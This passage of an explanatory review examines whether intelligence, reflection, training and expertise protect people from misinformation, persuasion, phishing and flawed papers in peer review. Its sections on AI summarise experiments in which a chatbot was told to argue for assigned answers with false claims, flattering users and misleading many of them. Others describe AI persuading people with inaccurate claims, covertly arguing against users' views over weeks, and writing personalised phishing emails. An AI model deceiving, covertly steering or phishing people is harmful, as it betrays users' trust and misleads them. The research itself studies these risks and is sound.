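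Reflection affected people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones more than any other personal trait in the analysis. High scorers were also somewhat more suspicious of headlines in general, but this effect was separate and smaller.

Education made much less difference. Educated people were slightly more likely to believe headlines, true or false, and not clearly better at telling them apart. Sultan's team points to other research in which even professors trusted websites because they looked official and sounded objective. But the analysis estimated all these effects together (apart from familiarity), so the figure for education is a comparison between people with similar CRT scores. If schooling improves reflection, or if reflective people stay in school longer, that part of education's effect is counted under reflection in the table. The result also may not hold everywhere. In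 *Hungarian, lazy, and biased* (Faragó, Krekó and Orosz, 2023), a survey of 991 Hungarians, education predicted the ability to tell true news from false about as well as CRT scores did, even after allowing for those scores.

Familiarity had by far the strongest effect on belief. People were much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, which made them more accurate on true headlines but less accurate on false ones. This result comes from a separate analysis of only six experiments and relies on people's own reports of what they had seen. However, Sultan and colleagues cite experiments on repetition that found the same effect at different levels of cognitive ability, and even among people who already knew the right answer. Intelligence may therefore offer little protection against a false claim that is repeated often enough.

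These experiments probably exaggerate how much reflection helps in daily life, because they ask people whether each headline is true. This prompts people to think, and according to Stanovich, ability should matter most when people are prompted. About half the headlines were also false, a much higher share than most people see online. Judgement and behaviour can also differ. Older people judged headlines better than younger people did, but other studies have found that they share more false news.

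### Do skilled reasoners defend their party?

The best-known evidence that skill can make bias worse comes from Dan Kahan and colleagues, who gave 1,111 Americans a numeracy test and then a small table of results. Some people's table was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to have done harm, because only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others. It looks effective at first because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Numerate people were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

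Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures for cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The correct answer supported gun control in some versions and opposed it in others. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with about 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan's explanation was that numerate people accepted the obvious answer when they liked it and did the arithmetic only when they didn't.

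Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the difference between those two figures. Emil Persson and colleagues, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, did not find that bias grew with numeracy. Neither did Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. Numerate people in these studies still showed political bias, but no more than others did, which resembles what Stanovich and West found with the cars.

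Sultan's team found a small effect of the kind Kahan predicted in the headline data. A headline's political slant influenced high CRT scorers more than low scorers, with an estimate of 0.16. The team recommends caution because the effect is so small, and they say they can't explain why it didn't appear in larger studies of motivated reasoning.

A rough calculation from their estimates shows that it makes little difference. The table below gives the change in a reader's tendency to call a headline true when their CRT score is one unit higher on the model's scale. The 0.66 benefit for discrimination is split equally between accepting true headlines and rejecting false ones. The slanted headlines are one unit more or less congenial than average.

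| Headline | Better discrimination | General suspicion | Political slant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and congenial | +0.33 | −0.19 | +0.16 | +0.30 |
| True and uncongenial | +0.33 | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| False and congenial | −0.33 | −0.19 | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| False and uncongenial | −0.33 | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.68 |

Pennycook and Rand found that reflective readers are still less likely to believe a false story that flatters their side. But they are no more likely than other readers to believe true stories they don't want to hear. On these figures, the main danger for a clever partisan is dismissing something true. A deceiver could exploit this by persuading such people that accurate reports are the other side's propaganda.

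The Hungarian survey found a different weakness. Faragó's team used 15 true and 15 false headlines, some favourable to Viktor Orbán's government, some unfavourable and some not political. Among opposition voters, higher CRT scores went with less belief in false headlines of every kind. Among government voters, higher scores went with less belief in false non-political headlines (a correlation of −0.18), but had almost no relation to belief in false political headlines, whichever side those favoured (−0.02 and −0.01). These voters did not use their reasoning skill to defend pro-government stories, but it didn't protect them either. The researchers say that pro-government media in Hungary ran systematic disinformation campaigns at that time. Reflection may do little for people whose usual sources all agree on the same falsehood, because they have nothing reliable to check it against. The survey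 can't confirm this, since government and opposition voters also differed in other ways.

### Conspiracy theories, empty profundity and gullibility

Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, combined 145 samples and found a correlation of −0.19 between reflective thinking and belief in conspiracy theories. The correlation was similar whether researchers used tests such as the Cognitive Reflection Test or asked people how they usually think, and there was no sign that journals had favoured positive results. The relationship is real but weak. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 44% of people with above-average reflection would also have above-average belief in conspiracies, compared with 56% of people with below-average reflection.

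Yelbuz and colleagues suggest that reflective thinking could protect people from believing conspiracy theories, but nearly all the evidence is correlational. They knew of only six experiments that could test whether making people more reflective changes what they believe. Reflective people may also differ in schooling, income, trust in institutions or choice of friends, and any of these could affect how many conspiracy theories they hear and accept. Studies of news headlines have the same problem. Someone who practises the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) until they get full marks may be no harder to fool than before.

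In an earlier study, *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Pennycook and other colleagues asked people how profound they found meaningless sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which a computer had assembled grammatically from impressive words. People who found them more profound tended to score lower on reflection, verbal ability, fluid intelligence and numeracy. The researchers also included genuine inspirational quotations, to check whether people with high test scores simply disliked this sort of language. Reflective people were better at separating the quotations from the nonsense, so they weren't just sceptical of all such language.

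In all these studies, participants have little at stake, and the material stays the same whatever they do. A swindler on the telephone can answer objections, change the story when the victim hesitates, notice that the victim is lonely, and spend months becoming a friend. The victim has to judge the person as well as the claim, and this may well take a different kind of ability.

In *I Should Have Known Better* (2020), Alessandra Teunisse and colleagues found some support for that idea using a gullibility questionnaire they had developed. It asks people how easily others persuade them and how well they notice signs that someone is untrustworthy. More gullible people tended to have lower social intelligence, meaning skill at understanding and dealing with others, but not lower general intelligence. This evidence is limited because people rated their own gullibility. Scam victims scored higher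 than members of a sceptics' society, but people who have recently been cheated have an obvious reason to describe themselves as gullible, and committed sceptics have an obvious reason to avoid doing so.

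## Persuasion experiments and advance warnings

In persuasion experiments, researchers measure how many people come to agree with a view after someone argues for it in writing or live conversation. Much of this persuasion is honest, so people who change their minds have not necessarily made a mistake.

### Intelligence, knowledge and enjoyment of thinking

In *Self-esteem and intelligence affect influenceability* (1992), Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled earlier experiments to test McGuire's two-step model. People of lower intelligence were easier to influence than people of higher intelligence. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem. Rhodes and Wood thought that people with low self-esteem took in less of the message, while people with high self-esteem were more confident in their own opinions.

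Persuasion peaked at moderate self-esteem, a pattern McGuire's model can produce. The intelligence result matches his prediction for simple messages. Experimenters usually write messages that their participants can follow, so they probably tested mostly simple ones. Testing his more surprising prediction, that intelligent people are the easiest to persuade with a complicated argument they can't fault, requires messages that many participants fail to understand.

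People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, tend to resist bad arguments and accept good ones, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. They are not harder to persuade in general. In *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* (1983), John Cacioppo, Richard Petty and Katherine Morris gave students either strong or weak arguments for an unwelcome university policy. The quality of the arguments made more difference to students who enjoyed thinking. Curtis Haugtvedt, Petty and Cacioppo later found that attractive endorsers in advertisements had more influence on people who didn't enjoy thinking.

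Knowledge of the topic may work similarly. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) argued in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people who can recall little about a subject find it hard to assess the arguments, so they rely on cues such as who is speaking.

People who enjoy thinking are also better at detecting false claims, but only some of them. George (2025), in *Political affiliation or need for cognition?*, asked 508 Americans to judge whether 20 social media posts about health were honest. They were right 66% of the time, though only 31% recognised an advertisement for an over-the-counter diabetes "cure" as dishonest. Need for cognition, or enjoyment of thinking, was the only factor that predicted success across all the posts, but it predicted success on only seven of them when George analysed each post individually.

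### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments using questions with right answers, so they could tell when persuasion had misled someone. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard, and participants got about half right.

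Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to make false claims. It built a good or bad track record over the first four questions, and on the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

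The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, they had been unsure about this question, and the adviser was right half the time. In the third, they had been confident and correct, and the adviser was always wrong.

| Participant's first answer | Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
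|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference. An adviser that had been wrong every time still talked 48% of people out of a correct answer in which they had been about 95% confident. Each group in the third experiment had only 39 to 61 people, so the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and the gap between 48% and 38% could be chance. But 48% is far above the roughly 3% whom Jones and colleagues would have expected to switch by chance. The conversation mattered a great deal, since fewer than 20% of people without feedback switched when the AI stated its answer without discussion.

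People who enjoyed thinking were harder to persuade. Across the first three experiments, an increase of one standard deviation in need for cognition went with a fall of 3.9 percentage points in the adviser's success, so someone one standard deviation above average would switch about 8 points less often than someone one standard deviation below. By comparison, feedback in the third experiment cut the always-wrong adviser's success by 27 points. The need for cognition result came from an exploratory analysis of ten subscales and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054). The link between need for cognition and changes in confidence was clearer.

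The 3.9-point effect is also an average across true and false advice, although the analysis controlled for whether the adviser was right. People high in need for cognition may have been better at spotting bad arguments, or just more reluctant to change their minds.

People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers but were no harder to persuade. In probability, they were if anything slightly easier to persuade. This is weak evidence about real experts, because the participants were psychology undergraduates at one American university in the first three experiments and adults recruited online in the fourth. They rated their own expertise after the conversations, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced".

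The design also removed much of the advantage that expertise normally gives. The researchers chose each person's questions according to how confident that person was, so a student who knew a lot of physics was no more sure of the answers she discussed than anyone else was. Outside the experiment, she would be sure of more answers, which should protect her. When people's first answers were right, the adviser's estimated success fell from 82% among those who were 50% confident to 60% among those who were 90% confident. But confidence is a poor indicator of knowledge, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

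The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. On the last question, the human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth but only 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The AI's figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. Listeners may be used to liars who argue badly, which could leave them less protected against a fluent AI.

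Participants were also poor at recognising bad intentions. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser noticed that it kept making mistakes, but thought it was about as likely to be making honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them. Advisers that flattered people in their first message succeeded more often, even after the researchers allowed for how the person had opened the conversation. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

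Participants received no money for correct answers, and few people care much about how smooth billiard balls are. People with money at stake might have argued back harder.

### Political arguments with an AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, studied opinions that people care more about. In text conversations of about 14 minutes, AI models or human persuaders argued for positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance. In the first experiment, the AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters moved them by about 8.

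The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied (correlation of 0.05).

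These conversations could have been a good test of McGuire's prediction about complicated messages, but the main results don't show how persuasion varied with education or cognitive ability. The closest result is that the AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and by 5.4 points among people who knew more. This compares the AI with human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether knowledgeable people were harder to persuade overall. Of the 14 listener characteristics Hackenburg and colleagues tested in this way, only knowledge and prior opinion clearly changed the AI's lead.

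### Teaching people the tricks in advance

In the instructions for their first experiment, Jones's team warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. Most still gave in on the last question, so a general warning like this doesn't seem to help much.

Inoculation is a more specific kind of warning. McGuire also developed it in the 1960s, by analogy with vaccines. People first hear that someone may try to mislead them, then see a weak example of the attempt and an explanation of what is wrong with it.

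Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five 90-second videos, each about one manipulation technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating or personal attacks. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or a neutral one, then rated social media posts, only some of which used the technique.

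The five videos improved viewers' ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. At the top of that range, the average viewer did better than about 75% of the control group. The gains were smaller for judging which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.32) and choosing which to share (0.10 to 0.22). People can learn to name a trick without becoming much better at deciding whom to trust, since honest people also use emotional language and false claims can be calm and coherent.

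The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked viewers one question within the next 24 hours. Viewers were slightly better at naming the technique in a headline than similar users who hadn't seen the videos. The effect size (Cohen's *h*) was 0.09, which is about 4 or 5 percentage points if half the comparison group answers correctly. The researchers had set 0.10 in advance as the smallest effect worth having. Each headline used the technique from the viewer's video, so some viewers may have picked the right answer because they had just heard the term.

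Education, numeracy and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made no consistent difference to how much people gained from the videos. This is good news for public campaigns, because the videos don't seem to help only people who were already good at the task. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Stanovich's view that intelligence matters more once something prompts people to think. The control group also had to rate how manipulative each post was, so both groups had a prompt, and the videos mainly added knowledge of the techniques. A small difference between more and less able people would also be hard to detect in experiments with about 1,000 participants each.

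Critics object that this kind of training may only make people more suspicious of everything, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found with an earlier exercise. Roozenbeek and colleagues compared people's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. This is much better than using manipulative posts alone, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Very trusting readers might flag 20% of manipulative posts and 5% of neutral ones, a difference of 15 points. If they only became more suspicious, they might flag 66% and 34%. The difference would roughly double, to 32 points, although d′, which measures how well they tell the posts apart, would still be about 0.8. A signal detection analysis would separate greater suspicion from better detection.

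Inoculation also wears off. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied a game in which players learn misinformation techniques by producing fake news. The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers kept retesting people, but faded within two months when they didn't. The repeated tests probably worked as reminders. Employers and schools could provide such reminders, but a single advertisement can't.

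### Persuasion over weeks and months

The effects of persuasion fade too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of a chatbot's effect on political opinions remained after a month. When Hackenburg's team contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore seldom changes someone's views for good, but a manipulator who stays in touch can renew the effect.

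In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21. These figures are group averages, so they don't show whether education or ability made a difference.

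The result suggests that subtle, occasional persuasion is weak even over two months. It also fits with *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which argues that the large effects seen in experiments have not appeared outside them. One likely reason is that paid participants sit through arguments that other people can walk away from.

But a chatbot that occasionally mentions economic policy is very different from a cult recruiter or a romance swindler. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that people often confuse persuasion with manipulation. Most of these experiments tested how well people assess reasons. Long-term manipulators can also make their targets dependent on them and isolate them from friends who might object, which ethics committees would not let researchers do to volunteers.

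Experimenters also assign people to a persuader at random so that the groups are comparable, whereas swindlers approach many people and concentrate on the few who keep replying. A technique that has little effect on the average person could still be very profitable for a swindler, and the average effect in an experiment wouldn't show whether those few were more or less intelligent than everyone else.

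## Simulated phishing attacks on trained employees

People in persuasion experiments know they are in a study, but employers can test staff without their knowledge by sending them fake phishing emails during ordinary work. The emails imitate common scams, such as bogus password resets or shared documents, and software records who clicks. In many programmes, anyone who clicks is taken to a page explaining the trick, which is called embedded training.

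Some simulated phishing emails are much more tempting than others, so a fall in click rates after training doesn't prove that the training worked. Suppose 31% of staff click on an email about holiday allowances in January and, after training, 2% click on one about a suspended account in August. The second email might have fooled only 2% in January too. To measure the effect of the training, the employer needs to send the same emails to a randomly chosen group that hasn't been trained.

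### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Both of those click rates come from a trial that Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a university hospital system in California, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses, and finance and IT staff. Each person got one email a month for eight months, drawn from a pool of ten.

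The hospital system randomly divided the staff into five groups. In four of them, people who clicked saw a training page. The page was either plain text or a series of questions, and its advice was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. People in the fifth group saw only an error message.

Training lowered the failure rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The table shows results for six of the ten emails, with the four trained groups averaged together.

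| Subject of the email | Clicked, untrained group | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Change to holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of email could therefore change the click rate by 29 points, far more than the training did. The 1.7-point average includes people who had never clicked and so had never seen a training page, so the effect on those who saw one may have been larger. But people closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the version, and finished only 24% of training sessions.

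Staff who had finished a question-and-answer session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had started but never finished one. The training may have taught them something, or those who finished may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation, because people who finished the plain-text version did no better than those who didn't. If careful people were just more likely to finish, those who finished the plain-text version should also have failed less often. However, anyone can scroll to the end of a text page, while the question-and-answer version requires an answer to every question, so finishing it may be a better sign of diligence. To settle this, researchers would have to persuade a randomly selected group of people to finish the training.

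The hospital system also requires everyone to take an online security course each year. Staff who had taken it in the past month failed the phishing tests about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This comparison had no untrained group, so a course with a permanent benefit would have produced the same result. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, since earlier studies cited by Ho's team found that scores on security quizzes return to their pre-training level within about five months.

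### Trials at other employers

Training did worse in an earlier trial. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed about 14,700 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails, and half of the staff saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails, and the other half on 5.2%.

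The training page may have given people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. However, only 151 people completed the survey.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training that staff at an American financial technology company took before the fake emails arrived. About 12,000 people watched lectures, and half of them also did practice exercises. Another 462 had no training. Afterwards, 10.5% of the trained staff and 9.8% of the untrained staff clicked. With so few untrained people, this trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

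Rozema and Davis also rated how hard each email was to recognise as phishing. The hard ones contained few visible mistakes and resembled messages that staff normally receive. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones. The benefit of training seemed 9 to 10 percentage points larger for hard emails than for easy ones, but this was partly because trained staff clicked on easy emails more often than untrained staff did. The estimate also depends on splitting an already small group of 462 untrained people into three, so it is only weak evidence that training helps against the most convincing emails.

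Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They studied more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies under one European owner. Anyone who fell for a test had to complete a short course before returning to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

Compulsory training may work better than a training page people can close, but this study can't show that it does, because it had no untrained group and the emails changed during the year. The share of employees who fell for each email ranged from zero to 36%, so a different mix of emails could have halved the failure rate even if employees had learned nothing.

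Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again. This could happen without any training, because only about 5% of the emails in the study succeeded. At that rate, someone who received five more emails would have a 77% chance of not falling for any of them.

A more informative finding is that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. Training could explain this, but so could familiarity with the company, since someone who started last week doesn't know what a normal message from the personnel department looks like.

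### Knowledge and attention

Stanovich's account of rational thinking predicts that knowledge helps only when something makes people notice that they need it. Phishing trials support this prediction fairly well.

In their 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues put a warning above some of the fake emails to say that they looked suspicious. Staff who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in an equally large group that saw none. The short warning cut clicks by almost two-thirds, far more than any training page did. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion was not measurably better. Only the fakes carried the new warnings in this trial. Real warnings would probably do less, because filters also flag some legitimate emails and people may learn to ignore the warnings.

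Some of the same researchers later tried to separate the effect of teaching employees about phishing from the effect of reminding them about it (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*). They sent three fake phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. In one group, people who typed their login details into the fake website saw a training page. In another, people who did so received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received no feedback.

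Among people who failed at least once, 10 of 127 in the control group entered their details all three times, compared with 1 of 151 in the training group and 2 of 136 in the warned group. The researchers concluded that training works by reminding people about phishing, and that its content adds little. That seems plausible, but the warning also threatened people with extra work in front of their boss, so fear of embarrassment could have produced the same result.

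Interviews with 25 of the employees support the researchers' conclusion. Twenty of them had failed at least two of the three tests, and almost none of those 20 had read the training page, usually because they were busy or thought they already knew what it said. They could describe the usual signs of phishing but weren't looking for them while they worked through a full inbox. One said, "You just click: Next, next, next". The interviewees were volunteers, and people may rather say they were busy than admit they didn't know something. Still, if their account is right, a more intelligent employee with the same inbox might do little better.

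### Which employees click

The trials provide little evidence about education, but Lain's 15-month study compared types of job. Shop workers who mainly used a single program were the most likely to fall for the emails. Office staff who used computers all day, including IT workers, were not measurably less likely to fall for them than people who rarely used computers. But the office staff reported 22% of the fake emails they received to the IT department, compared with 10% for people who rarely used computers and 8% for the shop workers.

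Employees aged 18 and 19 clicked the most. Those over 60 were among the least likely to click, but they were still working, so this result can't show how cognitive decline affects susceptibility in old age.

Clicks on simulated phishing emails were more concentrated in certain people than chance would produce. In San Diego, 56% of staff clicked at least once in eight months, and 3.5% clicked at least four times. If everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email, about 66% would have clicked at least once and fewer than 1% at least four times. Some of the repeat clickers may simply open more of their email.

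*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined repeat clicking among 19,341 university staff, including academics, who each received up to 17 fake emails between 2016 and 2020. Someone who had clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for someone who hadn't. Clicking may itself make people careless, because they find that nothing bad happens, or some people may have been more likely to click all along.

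Hydari and colleagues estimate that the click itself adds between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points to the chance of clicking next time. Lasting differences between people account for nearly nine-tenths of the tendency to click again if the lower figure is right, and about two-fifths if the higher one is. An earlier click added about 4 points when the next email used entirely different tactics, such as urgency or the promise of money, and 11 points when it used the same ones. People may therefore be vulnerable to particular kinds of trick as well as to phishing in general.

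These lasting differences might come from intelligence, but equally from technical knowledge, workload or a job that involves opening links from strangers. None of these trials gave staff an intelligence test, so they can't show whether clever employees are harder to phish.

Clicking on a phishing email also doesn't mean that a person has lost anything. At Hydari's university, people clicked on 12.5% of the fake emails, but in the campaigns that asked for login details, they entered any in response to only 3.0% of the emails. Even those details may have been false, and employers usually can't check because they avoid recording what people type.

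The trials used only simulated phishing emails, so they can't show whether employees could tell phishing from legitimate mail or were suspicious of email in general. Lain's team did count the emails that staff reported from their ordinary mail, and about half of those 7,191 were harmless.

### Security professionals

These trials don't give a separate click rate for security staff, who should be the hardest employees to phish. Tóth's team excluded them because some knew about the tests in advance. The best-known evidence about them therefore comes from individual cases.

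In March 2025 the security specialist Troy Hunt described on his blog how he had been phished. Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have appeared in a data breach. He was jet-lagged when he received an email claiming that Mailchimp, the service he used for his newsletter, had restricted his account after a spam complaint. He entered his password and a one-time code on a fake site, and realised his mistake moments later. By then the attackers had copied his mailing list of about 16,000 addresses.

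Hunt certainly had training. He wrote that his password manager had failed to fill in his details, which should have warned him that he was on the wrong site. He typed them in anyway, partly because this also happens with legitimate companies that use more than one web address.

UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers recommend password managers and two-factor authentication over more training, but Hunt was using both when he was fooled. A physical security key would have been safer, because it won't work on a fake site even if its owner is fooled.

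The second case involves KnowBe4, the company that supplied the annual security course in San Diego. In July 2024 it announced it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. The applicant had used a stolen American identity and a stock photograph altered with AI, and had passed a background check and four video interviews. The new employee's company laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security software detected the malware, and the company said it lost no data.

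This attack used a forged identity rather than phishing, and it mainly deceived recruiters following a routine hiring process. Knowing how to teach people about suspicious emails doesn't necessarily help with spotting a forged identity. Like Hunt, the victims had no particular reason to be suspicious.

### Phishing emails written by AI

AI makes it cheaper to write personalised phishing emails, the kind that works best. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues, AI models researched people online and wrote them personalised phishing emails. About 54% of recipients clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The experiment had only 101 participants across four groups, so the AI could have been somewhat better or worse than the experts, but both clearly beat the ordinary emails. AI models have improved a great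 deal since then.

Rozema and Davis point out that AI-written emails lack the bad grammar and other flaws that have traditionally made phishing easier to recognise. A well-written fake could reassure staff who have learned to look for such mistakes. Attackers also no longer need to save their most convincing emails for a few valuable targets, so more employees will probably receive the kind that fooled the most people in these trials.

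## Fake and flawed papers sent to expert reviewers

A scientist who reviews a paper for a journal usually knows the subject, is looking for faults and has weeks to find them, whereas employees give most emails a few seconds. If expertise and attention are enough to protect people from deception, peer reviewers should be very hard to fool.

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who advise whether to publish it. According to American Scientist's *A Troubled Tradition*, journals usually expect reviewers to read carefully and take on only papers they are qualified to judge. Reviewers consider whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow from the results. They normally see finished tables and graphs, not the raw data. Richard Smith, a former editor of the British Medical Journal (BMJ), wrote in *Peer Review* (2006) that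 it is "vanishingly rare" for a reviewer to ask for the raw data, repeat the analyses and check all the references.

Reviewers assume that authors did what they describe, and this is usually safe. In a 2009 analysis of pooled surveys, Daniele Fanelli found that about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating or falsifying data at least once. The true figure is probably higher.

### Errors planted on purpose

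In the best-controlled studies, editors plant errors in a paper and send it to many reviewers. William Baxt and colleagues did this in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), using a paper about an invented migraine drug trial that contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied, all from an emergency medicine journal, found about a third of the major errors on average. Two-thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

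BMJ reviewers did about as well. In a trial reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. They most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that patients weren't assigned to treatments truly at random.

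Reviewers probably notice more than these counts show. Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor who unknowingly took part in another BMJ study of this kind, wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had listed three fatal flaws and said the paper would probably never be publishable. She had offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked her to. Schroter's team accept that some of their own reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper.

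But stopping early can't explain why the 15 reviewers in Baxt's study who recommended acceptance found only 17% of the major errors, while those who recommended rejection found 39%. Readers can also miss plain contradictions. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial.

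The BMJ trial also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-study package or no training. On the next paper, the self-study group found 3.14 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. On the last paper, about six months later, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

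Training had a more lasting effect on how harshly reviewers judged papers. In the self-study group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of untrained reviewers. Every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so the higher rates could reflect either better judgement or greater harshness.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve the quality of reviews. The trials' results varied enough that a modest benefit remains possible.

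Seniority doesn't seem to help much either. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics did not predict better reviews, and reviewers who had finished their training within the past ten years did slightly better than those who had finished earlier. All the reviewers were already experts, though, so the study can't show how experts compare with laypeople.

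### Test submissions to journals

Reviewers in the BMJ trial knew the papers were part of a study. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci avoided this problem in 1982 by deceiving the journals. They took 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, replaced the authors and institutions with invented ones such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

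Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. Nine articles went on to a full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws". These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. At that rate, at least eight out of nine papers would fail about 44% of the time by chance alone, so the rejections do not prove prejudice against unknown institutions, though many readers thought they did.

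The same journals had accepted all of these articles before, so the result suggests that acceptance depends heavily on something other than quality, which might be luck or the authors' reputation. To find out which, Peters and Ceci would have needed a control group of articles that kept their prestigious names.

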